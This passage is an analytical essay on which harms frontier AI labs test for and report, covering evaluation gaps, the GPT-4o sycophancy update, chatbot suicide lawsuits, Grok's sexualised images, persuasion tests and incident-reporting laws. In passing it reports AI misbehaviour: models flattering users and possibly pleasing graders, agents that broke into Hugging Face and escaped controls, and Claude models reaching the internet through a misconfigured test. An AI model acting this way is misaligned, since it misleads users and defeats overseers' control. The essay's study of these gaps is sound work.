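The average score for environmental cost fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to about 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Reporting on bias also declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the thin reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods, which can prevent even willing developers from evaluating it. They contrast this with environmental impact. Developers had already shown that they could report it, so not reporting it later looks more like a choice.

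The contrast is useful but simplifies both cases. The environmental averages cover different companies in different years. Anthropic scored 0 for all nine of its releases, so it had no environmental reporting to drop. A report could also earn a point just for naming the type of chip and the length of training, which companies may now be hiding from competitors. Emissions depend on where the electricity comes from, and one interviewee said that some firms that rent out computing power won't tell customers where their data centres are. This is a better excuse for a small developer than for Google, which runs its own data centres.

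Privacy can be tested. Nobody can prove that a model will never reveal personal data, but testers can check whether it repeats data they know it was trained on, and outsiders carried out 162 privacy evaluations. Google averaged 1.3 on privacy and Anthropic 0.1, although both can read the same research on methods. A lack of good methods is therefore a better explanation for a developer running a weak privacy test than for it running none.

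When a lab reports no evaluation for a harm, the harm may be hard to test, or the lab may have chosen to leave it out. Comparing the lab with its own earlier reports, its competitors, and outsiders who have less access can help show which. If none of them has produced a useful test, the problem is probably hard, but if several have, the lab needs another reason for the gap, such as cost.

This comparison is less helpful for moderation labour, because outsiders can't evaluate it at all. Only the developer and its contractors know who labelled the data, in which countries and for how much. Reuel and colleagues attribute this gap to missing methods too, but pay and hours are ordinary business records. A developer could require its contractors to supply them and then publish them.

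### Reputation, regulation and politics

The team also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

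Interviewees gave two reasons for the attention to sensitive content. A university researcher said that companies already list toxic output as a corporate risk, whereas bias does less damage to their reputation. A startup employee said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. Outside evaluators have no product to protect, but about half of their 2,719 evaluations also concern sensitive content. Ease of measurement therefore probably matters a good deal, whoever does the testing.

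Politics seems to matter less. One company employee said that bias isn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". But the average score for bias had already fallen to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before the US government changed. A year later it had risen to 1.09, though that figure covers only 11 releases. Companies also respond differently to the same politics, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards on bias show.

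The researchers found interview participants through their own contacts. They also showed participants charts of the missing evaluations before asking for an explanation, which may have prompted some of the answers. Readers also don't know whether any of the five company employees worked at a frontier lab. Still, people seldom invent an unflattering motive for their own industry, so the remarks about reputation deserve some weight.

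Commercial interest does not explain the weapons tests well. The tests are expensive, and they have led Anthropic to block questions from legitimate biologists, who might otherwise be paying customers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* offers a more cynical explanation, in which AI companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology anyway. That may describe some of their publicity, but a company that wanted only publicity could get it without restricting its own product.

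Companies may be reluctant to publish bad news of any kind. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. If so, a harm can go unreported because researchers were reluctant to test for it.

### A close-knit field

The beliefs of the people who work on AI safety explain the weapons tests better. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes this group as an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and from the study of risks to humanity's survival. Online forums, career advice, forecasting, research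 papers and prize competitions help spread these ideas. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

The same few donors pay for much of this work. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Close ties to the labs are also common. For example, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. An outside evaluator may therefore be independent of a lab's management but share most of the lab staff's ideas about which dangers matter.

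*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives some idea of who the testers are. About 125 alignment researchers responded, most of them recruited through the forum LessWrong. The majority were under 30, 84% were men, about 55% were politically progressive and only four people called themselves conservative. If testers' politics decided what labs publish, labs might be expected to publish more about bias and the environment than they do. Employers' interests may outweigh testers' politics.

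The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Berg and colleagues suspect this is because progress in these areas is tangible, measurable and prestigious. Their company, AE Studio, favours neglected approaches, so it has a reason to see the popular ones this way. But most respondents thought current research covers the plausible approaches to alignment poorly.

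In mid-2024, AI researchers in general had quite different worries from the people who specialise in catastrophic risk, so a technical education alone doesn't explain the labs' priorities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. When asked what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, while malicious use, other misuse and misinformation each drew about 10%. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and the answers might be different now because it took place long before AI agents broke into real companies.

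Those specialists also work largely apart from AI ethics researchers, who study bias, fairness and accountability. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. The fields had produced almost equal numbers of papers, so the harms that labs neglect don't lack researchers. The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

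Researchers' training can affect what they recognise as a test. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces alignment research partly to control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves, and AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that the AI safety field doesn't yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluation. But Anthropic runs trials with people to evaluate biological weapons risks, so it has the expertise to study other harms this way.

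A close-knit field has advantages. Transformer points out that people who know and trust one another can share results quickly, whereas even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. This community also took AI risks seriously when most academics considered the subject fringe, and the hacking incidents of 2026 showed that at least some of its fears were reasonable. But a group that recognizes one danger early can still overlook others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers publish more of their methods and materials so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help expose errors in the tests researchers run, but it would be less useful for identifying subjects they never think to test.

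### Distance from the people harmed

A more diverse group of testers would probably choose somewhat different tests. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Hardly any respondents at companies named the environment, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations.

These differences are too small to explain much by themselves. Roughly 5% of people would put bias first with the survey's mix of about four men to every woman, compared with 6% if the numbers were equal. One person in a meeting can still raise a harm nobody else had considered, which a survey of main worries can't measure.

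*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on AI safety and anti-Black racism, argues that the AI safety movement's focus on catastrophe has shaped the labs' safety frameworks. It draws on work by Gebru and Torres, who connect the movement's intellectual roots to eugenics. An idea's history doesn't settle whether a particular test is worth running, and an engineered epidemic would kill Black people too. The paper also objects that companies design their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their models affect. That criticism doesn't depend on the history, and a lab could answer it by publishing whom it consulted and what changed as a result.

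Distance between evaluators and the people harmed best explains the gap on moderation labour, because the workers are often contractors in other countries with little influence over what a lab publishes. It explains the gap on fraud less well, since a lab employee's parents can also receive a fake kidnapping call.

### Do future risks crowd out present ones?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The reasoning behind such appeals, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes is unavailable for harms that already fall disproportionately on marginalised people. On the other side, some engineers complain that the demands of AI ethics, such as "justice" or "inclusivity", are too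 vague to build into a model.

The distraction argument depends on several claims all being true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into claims, including that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI and that this investment draws attention away from current harms. Either of these could be false. The paper also notes that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which fits what the interviewees said about toxic content.

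In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

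Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they considered more likely throughout. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

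This is good evidence about people who read the news, but labs and donors set the budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction and leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding and regulators' attention. One participant in *Studying People to Study AI* said that "the safety groups have money and presence", even at a conference meant to bring the two fields together. Strauss and colleagues found that only a low share of company research is on deployed systems, which also fits the distraction argument but doesn't show that a focus on catastrophic risks is the cause.

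The interviewees quoted by Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to reputation, politics, missing methods and a lack of staff, rather than to competition from catastrophic risks. The interview guide had no question about such competition, so this is only weak evidence that it plays no role. Still, a lab that stopped testing for weapons would have the same reasons not to report its electricity use.

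The same work can also sometimes serve both concerns. For example, a test of whether a model can manipulate people is relevant to both covert influence campaigns and romance scams. The two concerns compete most directly for specialists' time and for testing time before a release, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire more specialists and schedule more time for testing.

### The standpoint of those who record incidents

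The people who record incidents also have their own perspective. Richards and colleagues found that the most frequent contributors to the AI Incident Database are its current or former editors. The database was inspired by aviation safety and is intended mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. That design suits sudden failures better than slow harms.

The editors have to make many judgments, including what counts as an AI incident, which they call a foundational question in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that the politics, gender or nationality of contributors and reviewers may affect the databases, and recommends regular quality audits. It doesn't measure these influences, but finds that 47% of the AIAAIC incidents it examined took place in the United States.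 Americans use a lot of AI, but journalists and volunteers also notice American cases more easily.

Reporters need stories that editors will publish, and lawyers need cases they can win, so they are selective too. Journalists can also depend on funders they cover. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the donor whose influence its article examines. It published the criticism anyway, so funders don't always determine what people say.

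Mengesha and colleagues add that a harm is more likely to enter a database if the victim complains publicly and the subject is fashionable. They also note that governments may suppress terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. The databases could therefore miss some of the misuse that labs worry about most, as well as the everyday harms they neglect.

If the people who test AI systems and the people who record AI harms overlook the same group, comparing their work won't reveal the gap. Only 8% of developers' release reports mention the workers who label data and screen violent material, and none of the ten themes in the AI Incident Database's summer entries is about them.

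## What leads labs to add or drop a test?

When labs add tests gives some idea of what prompts them to do so. OpenAI published its first tests for flattery and emotional dependence months after those harms became public. As far as outsiders can tell, neither test has stopped a release. Laws in Europe, California and New York now require some tests and incident reports, but the two American laws mostly cover dangers that labs were already testing for.

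### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

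The flattery came from the way OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes that this signal and some other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

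OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had been evaluating Claude for sycophancy since 2022, so such tests were possible. OpenAI explained the gap by saying that the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. It also tested answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. It had newer tests for invented facts and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases.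 A model that harms ordinary users by pleasing them could easily pass a review designed this way.

OpenAI appears to have first published a sycophancy result in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released on 7 August 2025, 104 days after the update had reached all users. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the model may have learned to please the grader to some extent. Early data from real users are better evidence of an improvement, showing 69% less sycophancy for free users and 75% less for paying ones.

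The test came too late to affect the April update, which OpenAI withdrew because of what it saw in actual use. In May the company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

### Suicide and emotional dependence

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with a chatbot for months (described above). Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement in principle that covered several families' suits.

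OpenAI faced a similar case in 2025. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on 11 April after discussing it with ChatGPT for months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). His parents sued on 26 August. They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or notified his parents.

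The parents also argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, even though it was designed for long conversations. They write that the model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. Length may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI deliberately made the newer, multi-exchange test harder in other ways. But a perfect score on the single-question test was clearly poor evidence of how the model would handle a difficult conversation.

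Anthropic's results show the same problem. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6%. In longer conversations, the figures were 56% and 86%. The single-message results alone would have made the older model look almost as safe as the newer one.

OpenAI already had tests for suicide and self-harm when it added tests for emotional reliance and for users with delusions, psychosis or mania. It published results from both new tests on 27 October 2025 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The August version of ChatGPT's default model, released before these tests existed, avoided prohibited responses in 51% of the conversations about emotional reliance and 27% of those involving delusions, psychosis or mania. The updated October version scored 98% and 93%.

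These numbers make the August model look worse than it was in ordinary use, and probably make the improvement look larger than it was, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models had been getting wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. That improvement is substantial, but smaller than the one on the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the answers, so even experts often differ on what a good answer is.

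The new tests came about a year after Garcia sued Character.AI but only 62 days after the Raines sued OpenAI. The Raines' suit may have sped up OpenAI's work on the tests, but it didn't start it, because OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 card 19 days before the suit that it was developing tests for emotional dependence. OpenAI also listed emotional reliance and mental health emergencies among its current projects in a statement on the day of the suit.

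In August the company said these problems were hard to measure partly because they seemed rare. By October it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Although these percentages are small, with 850 million weekly users they would amount to about 1.3 million and 600,000 people, many of whom may have come to no harm.

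OpenAI made tests for emotional reliance and mental health a standard part of its checks before release. On 12 November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly worse than the October model on both. OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. The decision was defensible, since the new model still did better than the August version and early data from real users suggested a slight improvement on mental health. But OpenAI hadn't published a minimum score, so nobody outside the company could tell how large a decline would have stopped the release.

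OpenAI reacted more strictly to the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 than to the deaths. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it had responded with alignment tests that a model had to pass before most staff could use it. The company can reasonably argue that a model that escapes its controls threatens every other safeguard. Still, the intrusion apparently injured nobody, and the tests prompted by the deaths have no published pass mark.

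The mental-health tests have at least lasted and become more realistic. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and it now scores responses to users under 18 separately on self-harm, emotional reliance and four other subjects. Outsiders are testing for the same harm. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported in August that Transluce had found chatbots getting better at identifying suicide risk. Transluce plans to publish its testing tools by the end of the year.

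### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Reuters reported on the images on 2 January 2026, and French ministers referred them to prosecutors the same day. There had been earlier warnings, including in August 2025, when a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video generator would produce topless footage of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

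xAI responded by restricting the product. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tried Grok again in early February and found that it would still often make sexualised images of people, even when told that they had not consented.

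Journalists published this informal test about a month after the first reports. Grok Imagine had no public card, so readers had no results from xAI to compare with the journalists'.

Partly in response to the reports about Grok, the EU amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps and the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December, eleven months after the reports. The amendment does not require testing, but it gives companies with general-purpose image generators a strong reason to check that their safeguards work.

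| Harm | First reports in this case | Lawsuit or official action | First published test | Delay from report to test | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | April 2025 | August 2025, as part of the Raine suit | August 2025, by OpenAI | 3½ months | None known. OpenAI had already withdrawn the update |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2025, by OpenAI | 12 months | None known. GPT-5.1 came out despite slightly lower scores |
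| Sexualised images made with Grok | January 2026 | January 2026 | February 2026, by Reuters | 1 month | None known. xAI had already restricted the feature |

In all three scandals, the company changed its product before anyone published a test. OpenAI, for instance, released its improved model on 3 October and published the August model's poor scores three weeks later, next to the better ones. Public pressure seems to get products fixed fairly quickly, and published tests mostly show the results of fixes already made. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay, though, and the table omits harms that never led to a test.

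### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Labs also drop tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before the flattering update reached everyone. Persuasion had failed the severity criterion described earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess models before release for their ability to manipulate people, for example to swing elections. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

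In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion one of its "research categories". He had thought that including persuasion was one of the best features of the old framework, because the other labs' frameworks lacked it.

OpenAI's reasoning makes some sense for propaganda. The damage a campaign does depends on its audience and on who spreads it, and a company can look for networks of suspicious accounts after release. Looking for such networks is much less useful against a chatbot that influences its own users one at a time. The old persuasion tests might not have caught the flattery either, since they measured abilities such as changing people's minds in an argument.

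OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 included a test relevant to fraud, called MakeMePay. One model played a con artist and tried to talk another into handing over money. The test was a crude stand-in for a real scam, but it came closer to one than most of what labs publish now.

In November 2026, the three tracked categories in OpenAI's framework still didn't include persuasion, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover manipulation in theirs. OpenAI has nevertheless agreed to assess harmful manipulation by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to do so. The public may not see the results, because signatories send their full reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

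### What the laws require

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final version takes most of its definitions from SB 53.

Under all of these laws, testing and reporting are separate duties. A company must assess certain risks in advance and report certain events to the authorities afterwards. A harm may be covered by only one of these duties. The last two rows of the table apply the rules to a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot and to a model's intrusion into another company's network.

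| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Only developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish a framework | Mostly as in California |
| **Risks to assess** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the company identifies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control | Mostly as in California |
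| **Events to report** | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | Harm from one of the catastrophic risks above; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Mostly as in California |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
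| **Start** | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Teenager's suicide** | Assess only if the company identifies a systemic risk. Report if it learns that its model played a part | Neither | Neither |
| **Network intrusion** | Assess. Report if the breach is serious | Assess the catastrophic version. Report only in unusual cases | As in California |

### A suicide and an intrusion under the three laws

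Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the listed harms, and a single death is enough. A company that has signed the code must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, but it may never learn this. The Raines write in their complaint that they discovered ChatGPT's role only because they searched their son's devices after he died.

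The EU's rules on assessment are weaker for suicide, which is not among the code's four named risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, but this leaves a lot to their judgment. A lab could therefore be required to report a death even though it was not required to test for the behaviour that contributed to it.

California's SB 53 doesn't require labs to test for the risk that a chatbot's advice will lead to a user's suicide, or to report such a suicide. Its threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so even a hundred suicides after a hundred separate conversations would fall below it. Terrible advice from a chatbot doesn't count as a loss of control either. New York's law will have the same effect.

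Another California law, SB 243, partly fills this gap. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count won't include cases where a chatbot failed to detect that someone needed help.

The intrusion fits the laws on assessment much better, because the EU and both states require companies to consider cyberattacks by AI. Under the EU's code, a lab would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Breaking into a company's servers would probably count as one, though a lab might argue that a brief intrusion with no lasting damage wasn't serious.

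Even in California, the lab might not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion in damage. That leaves the rule on deception, which applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did get around the company's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether exploiting a software flaw is deception. The rule would be even less likely to cover the Claude models that got online through a misconfigured test environment.

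*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes some older American rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leak. But these rules depend on the damage an incident causes, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear duty to tell the public.

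### Do these laws narrow the gap?

The two state laws largely follow the labs' existing priorities. The labs' safety frameworks already covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and companies now have legal reasons to keep testing for them. The laws give them no similar reason to test for emotional dependence, fraud or bias. When time before a release is short, labs will presumably run the legally required tests first.

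In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize New York's law for deciding which models to cover by the resources used to train them, because an agent's danger also depends on what tools it has, where people use it and how much it does unsupervised. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading program that adapts to each device it reaches. A developer can't watch what happens to a model after others download it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from every company in the supply chain. They also warn that the law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

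Supporters of these laws can reply that narrow duties are easier to enforce. A regulator can count deaths and dollars, but it would struggle to prove that a company had tested inadequately for emotional dependence when clinicians disagree about a quarter of the answers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government gets powers to check. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and say California still needs to ensure it hears about enough serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office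 that receives the incident reports.

The argument from enforceability is convincing for tests but less so for reports. A company doesn't need an agreed measure of emotional dependence to report that a user died and that the user's family sent the company the conversations. Other industries collect reports of much smaller events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, most of which presumably hurt no passengers. An easily enforced rule is also of limited use if it might not cover even the Hugging Face intrusion.

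Lower thresholds would create another problem, because people are less willing to report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* therefore suggests separate systems for learning from incidents and for punishing companies. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. A state could similarly keep SB 53's narrow mandatory reports and add a protected channel for clinicians, teachers and companies that build on the labs' models.

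The EU's broader definition should do more to narrow the gap in reporting, but outsiders may not notice much difference because the reports go to regulators rather than public databases. California will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027, so researchers won't be able to match its incidents to particular models or system cards.

Lawmakers have otherwise dealt with everyday harms one at a time, usually after a scandal, as they did with nudification apps and companion chatbots. Fraud has many victims, but lawmakers haven't given labs a comparable duty to test their models for it. The $2,000 that the Colorado woman lost is far below California's threshold and probably wouldn't count as serious harm to property in the EU. The US Senate is discussing a broader proposal that would give AI companies a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that they are taking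 precautions. That could cover fraud and self-harm as well as cyberattacks, but regulators and courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable for each.

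## How would one audit the coverage?

A coverage audit compares a developer's tests with the harms that people report or expect, and records a reason for each gap. Nobody seems to have published one for a frontier lab, but much of the method exists. Two careful people could produce a useful first version in a spreadsheet, using public documents. The hardest parts are weighing a few serious incidents against many minor ones and accounting for unrecorded incidents.

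The best example to follow so far is the comparison of incidents with SEC filings by Allmendinger and colleagues, described earlier. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that kind of harm before the incident, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them. An auditor could compare incidents with system cards in the same way, checking whether the lab tested for the harm before the incident and whether its next card included a test for it.

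### Models, dates and sources

Suppose the audit covers every model that one lab released in 2026. The auditor should save a dated copy of each system card, because companies revise them, as OpenAI did six days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card. The auditor should also collect addenda, risk reports and outside testers' published results. Otherwise, a harm covered only in those documents would seem to have been missed.

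An audit also needs a rule for dating incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues used the date the harm began when the records gave one, and the database's date otherwise. The records gave a start date for 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents. Since incidents typically take about four months to enter the database, an audit in December should either stop counting in August or recount the later months the following spring.

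For incidents, the auditor needs at least two general databases and, if possible, a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as consumer complaints or court records.

### Categories

The audit's categories must at least separate fraud from biological weapons. The AI Risk Repository's seven domains are too broad for this because both harms fall under misuse. Its 24 subdomains separate the two but group weapons with cyberattacks, so an audit of frontier labs should split that subdomain.

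If the categories are very fine, most will contain only one or two incidents, and coders will disagree more often about where an incident belongs. A lab also can't predict exactly what a future incident will look like, so a fair auditor would check whether the lab tested for that kind of harm.

The auditor should write the definitions in a codebook before counting anything. Kong describes a concern among researchers that categories derived from theory or regulation can miss how deployed systems fail. A trial on 50 or so incidents would expose some of these omissions, and the auditor should then fix the definitions. An "other" category is useful because if many incidents end up there, the scheme has missed something.

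### Coding the tests and the incidents

Coders can score the depth of each test on the 0-to-3 scale from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which runs from no mention to a result that readers can interpret. That scale measures reporting, so coders should record separately how closely the test resembles the harm, including whether the lab tested long conversations or only single messages, whether it ran the finished product, and whether it considered people other than the user. They should also record whether a bad result has a stated consequence, such as a delayed release.

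For each incident, coders record who developed the system, how severe the harm was, and what failed. They should identify the developer from the underlying reports, because database labels follow different rules. For example, the AI Incident Database lists hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as "deployers" alongside Meta, a label that Allmendinger and colleagues didn't adopt.

An audit has to allow "unknown" as an answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes some uncertainty as unavoidable, including about an incident's cause and severity. An auditor would record the fake kidnapping in Colorado as fraud, with malicious use as the point of failure, an unknown developer, a $2,000 loss and considerable distress. Auditors should count cases with unknown details separately, since dropping them would exclude much of the fraud from the audit.

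Two people should code the same sample independently and report how often they agree, after allowing for chance. If they agree on 85% of incidents and would have agreed on 40% by guessing, the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. They should report kappa separately for each label, because some labels are much harder to assign than others. The two AI coders in Allmendinger and colleagues' study had agreement of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system.

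AI coders make large audits affordable, but people must be able to check their work. Allmendinger and colleagues had their main AI coder give a supporting quotation and an explanation for every label, and they published their codebooks. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also publishes its codebook, so an auditor could reuse its list of failure types.

### Harms that no incident record can hold

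A list of incidents excludes harms that haven't happened, such as a future epidemic, and seldom includes job losses or a teenager's gradual dependence on a chatbot. The auditor should add these as expected harms and note the source of each, such as an expert survey, a law or a complaint from the people affected. Yu and colleagues recommend mapping risks on a "Rumsfeld matrix", a grid of known and unknown risks, to find those that fixed tests miss.

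The spreadsheet should list expected harms separately from observed ones. A score of zero for biological weapons would suggest that they pose no danger, and an invented number of future incidents would make a forecast look like an observation.

### Severity weights

Suppose an audit finds 60 incidents of fraud, 20 of self-harm and 5 intrusions in which an AI agent broke into a company's network. If the auditor counts every incident equally, fraud ranks far ahead. If the auditor gives each fraud incident a weight of 1, each self-harm incident 10 and each intrusion 30, self-harm ranks first and fraud last. Raising the weight for intrusions to 50 puts intrusions first.

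| Weights for fraud, self-harm and intrusion | Scores | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 60, 20, 5 | Fraud, self-harm, intrusion |
| 1, 10, 30 | 60, 200, 150 | Self-harm, intrusion, fraud |
| 1, 10, 50 | 60, 200, 250 | Intrusion, self-harm, fraud |

Suppose the lab's tests have a depth of 1 for fraud, 2 for self-harm and 3 for intrusions. With equal weights, the lab seems to test the lowest-ranked harms most deeply. With weights of 1, 10 and 50, the depth of its tests matches the ranking. An auditor could therefore criticize or defend the lab just by choosing the weights.

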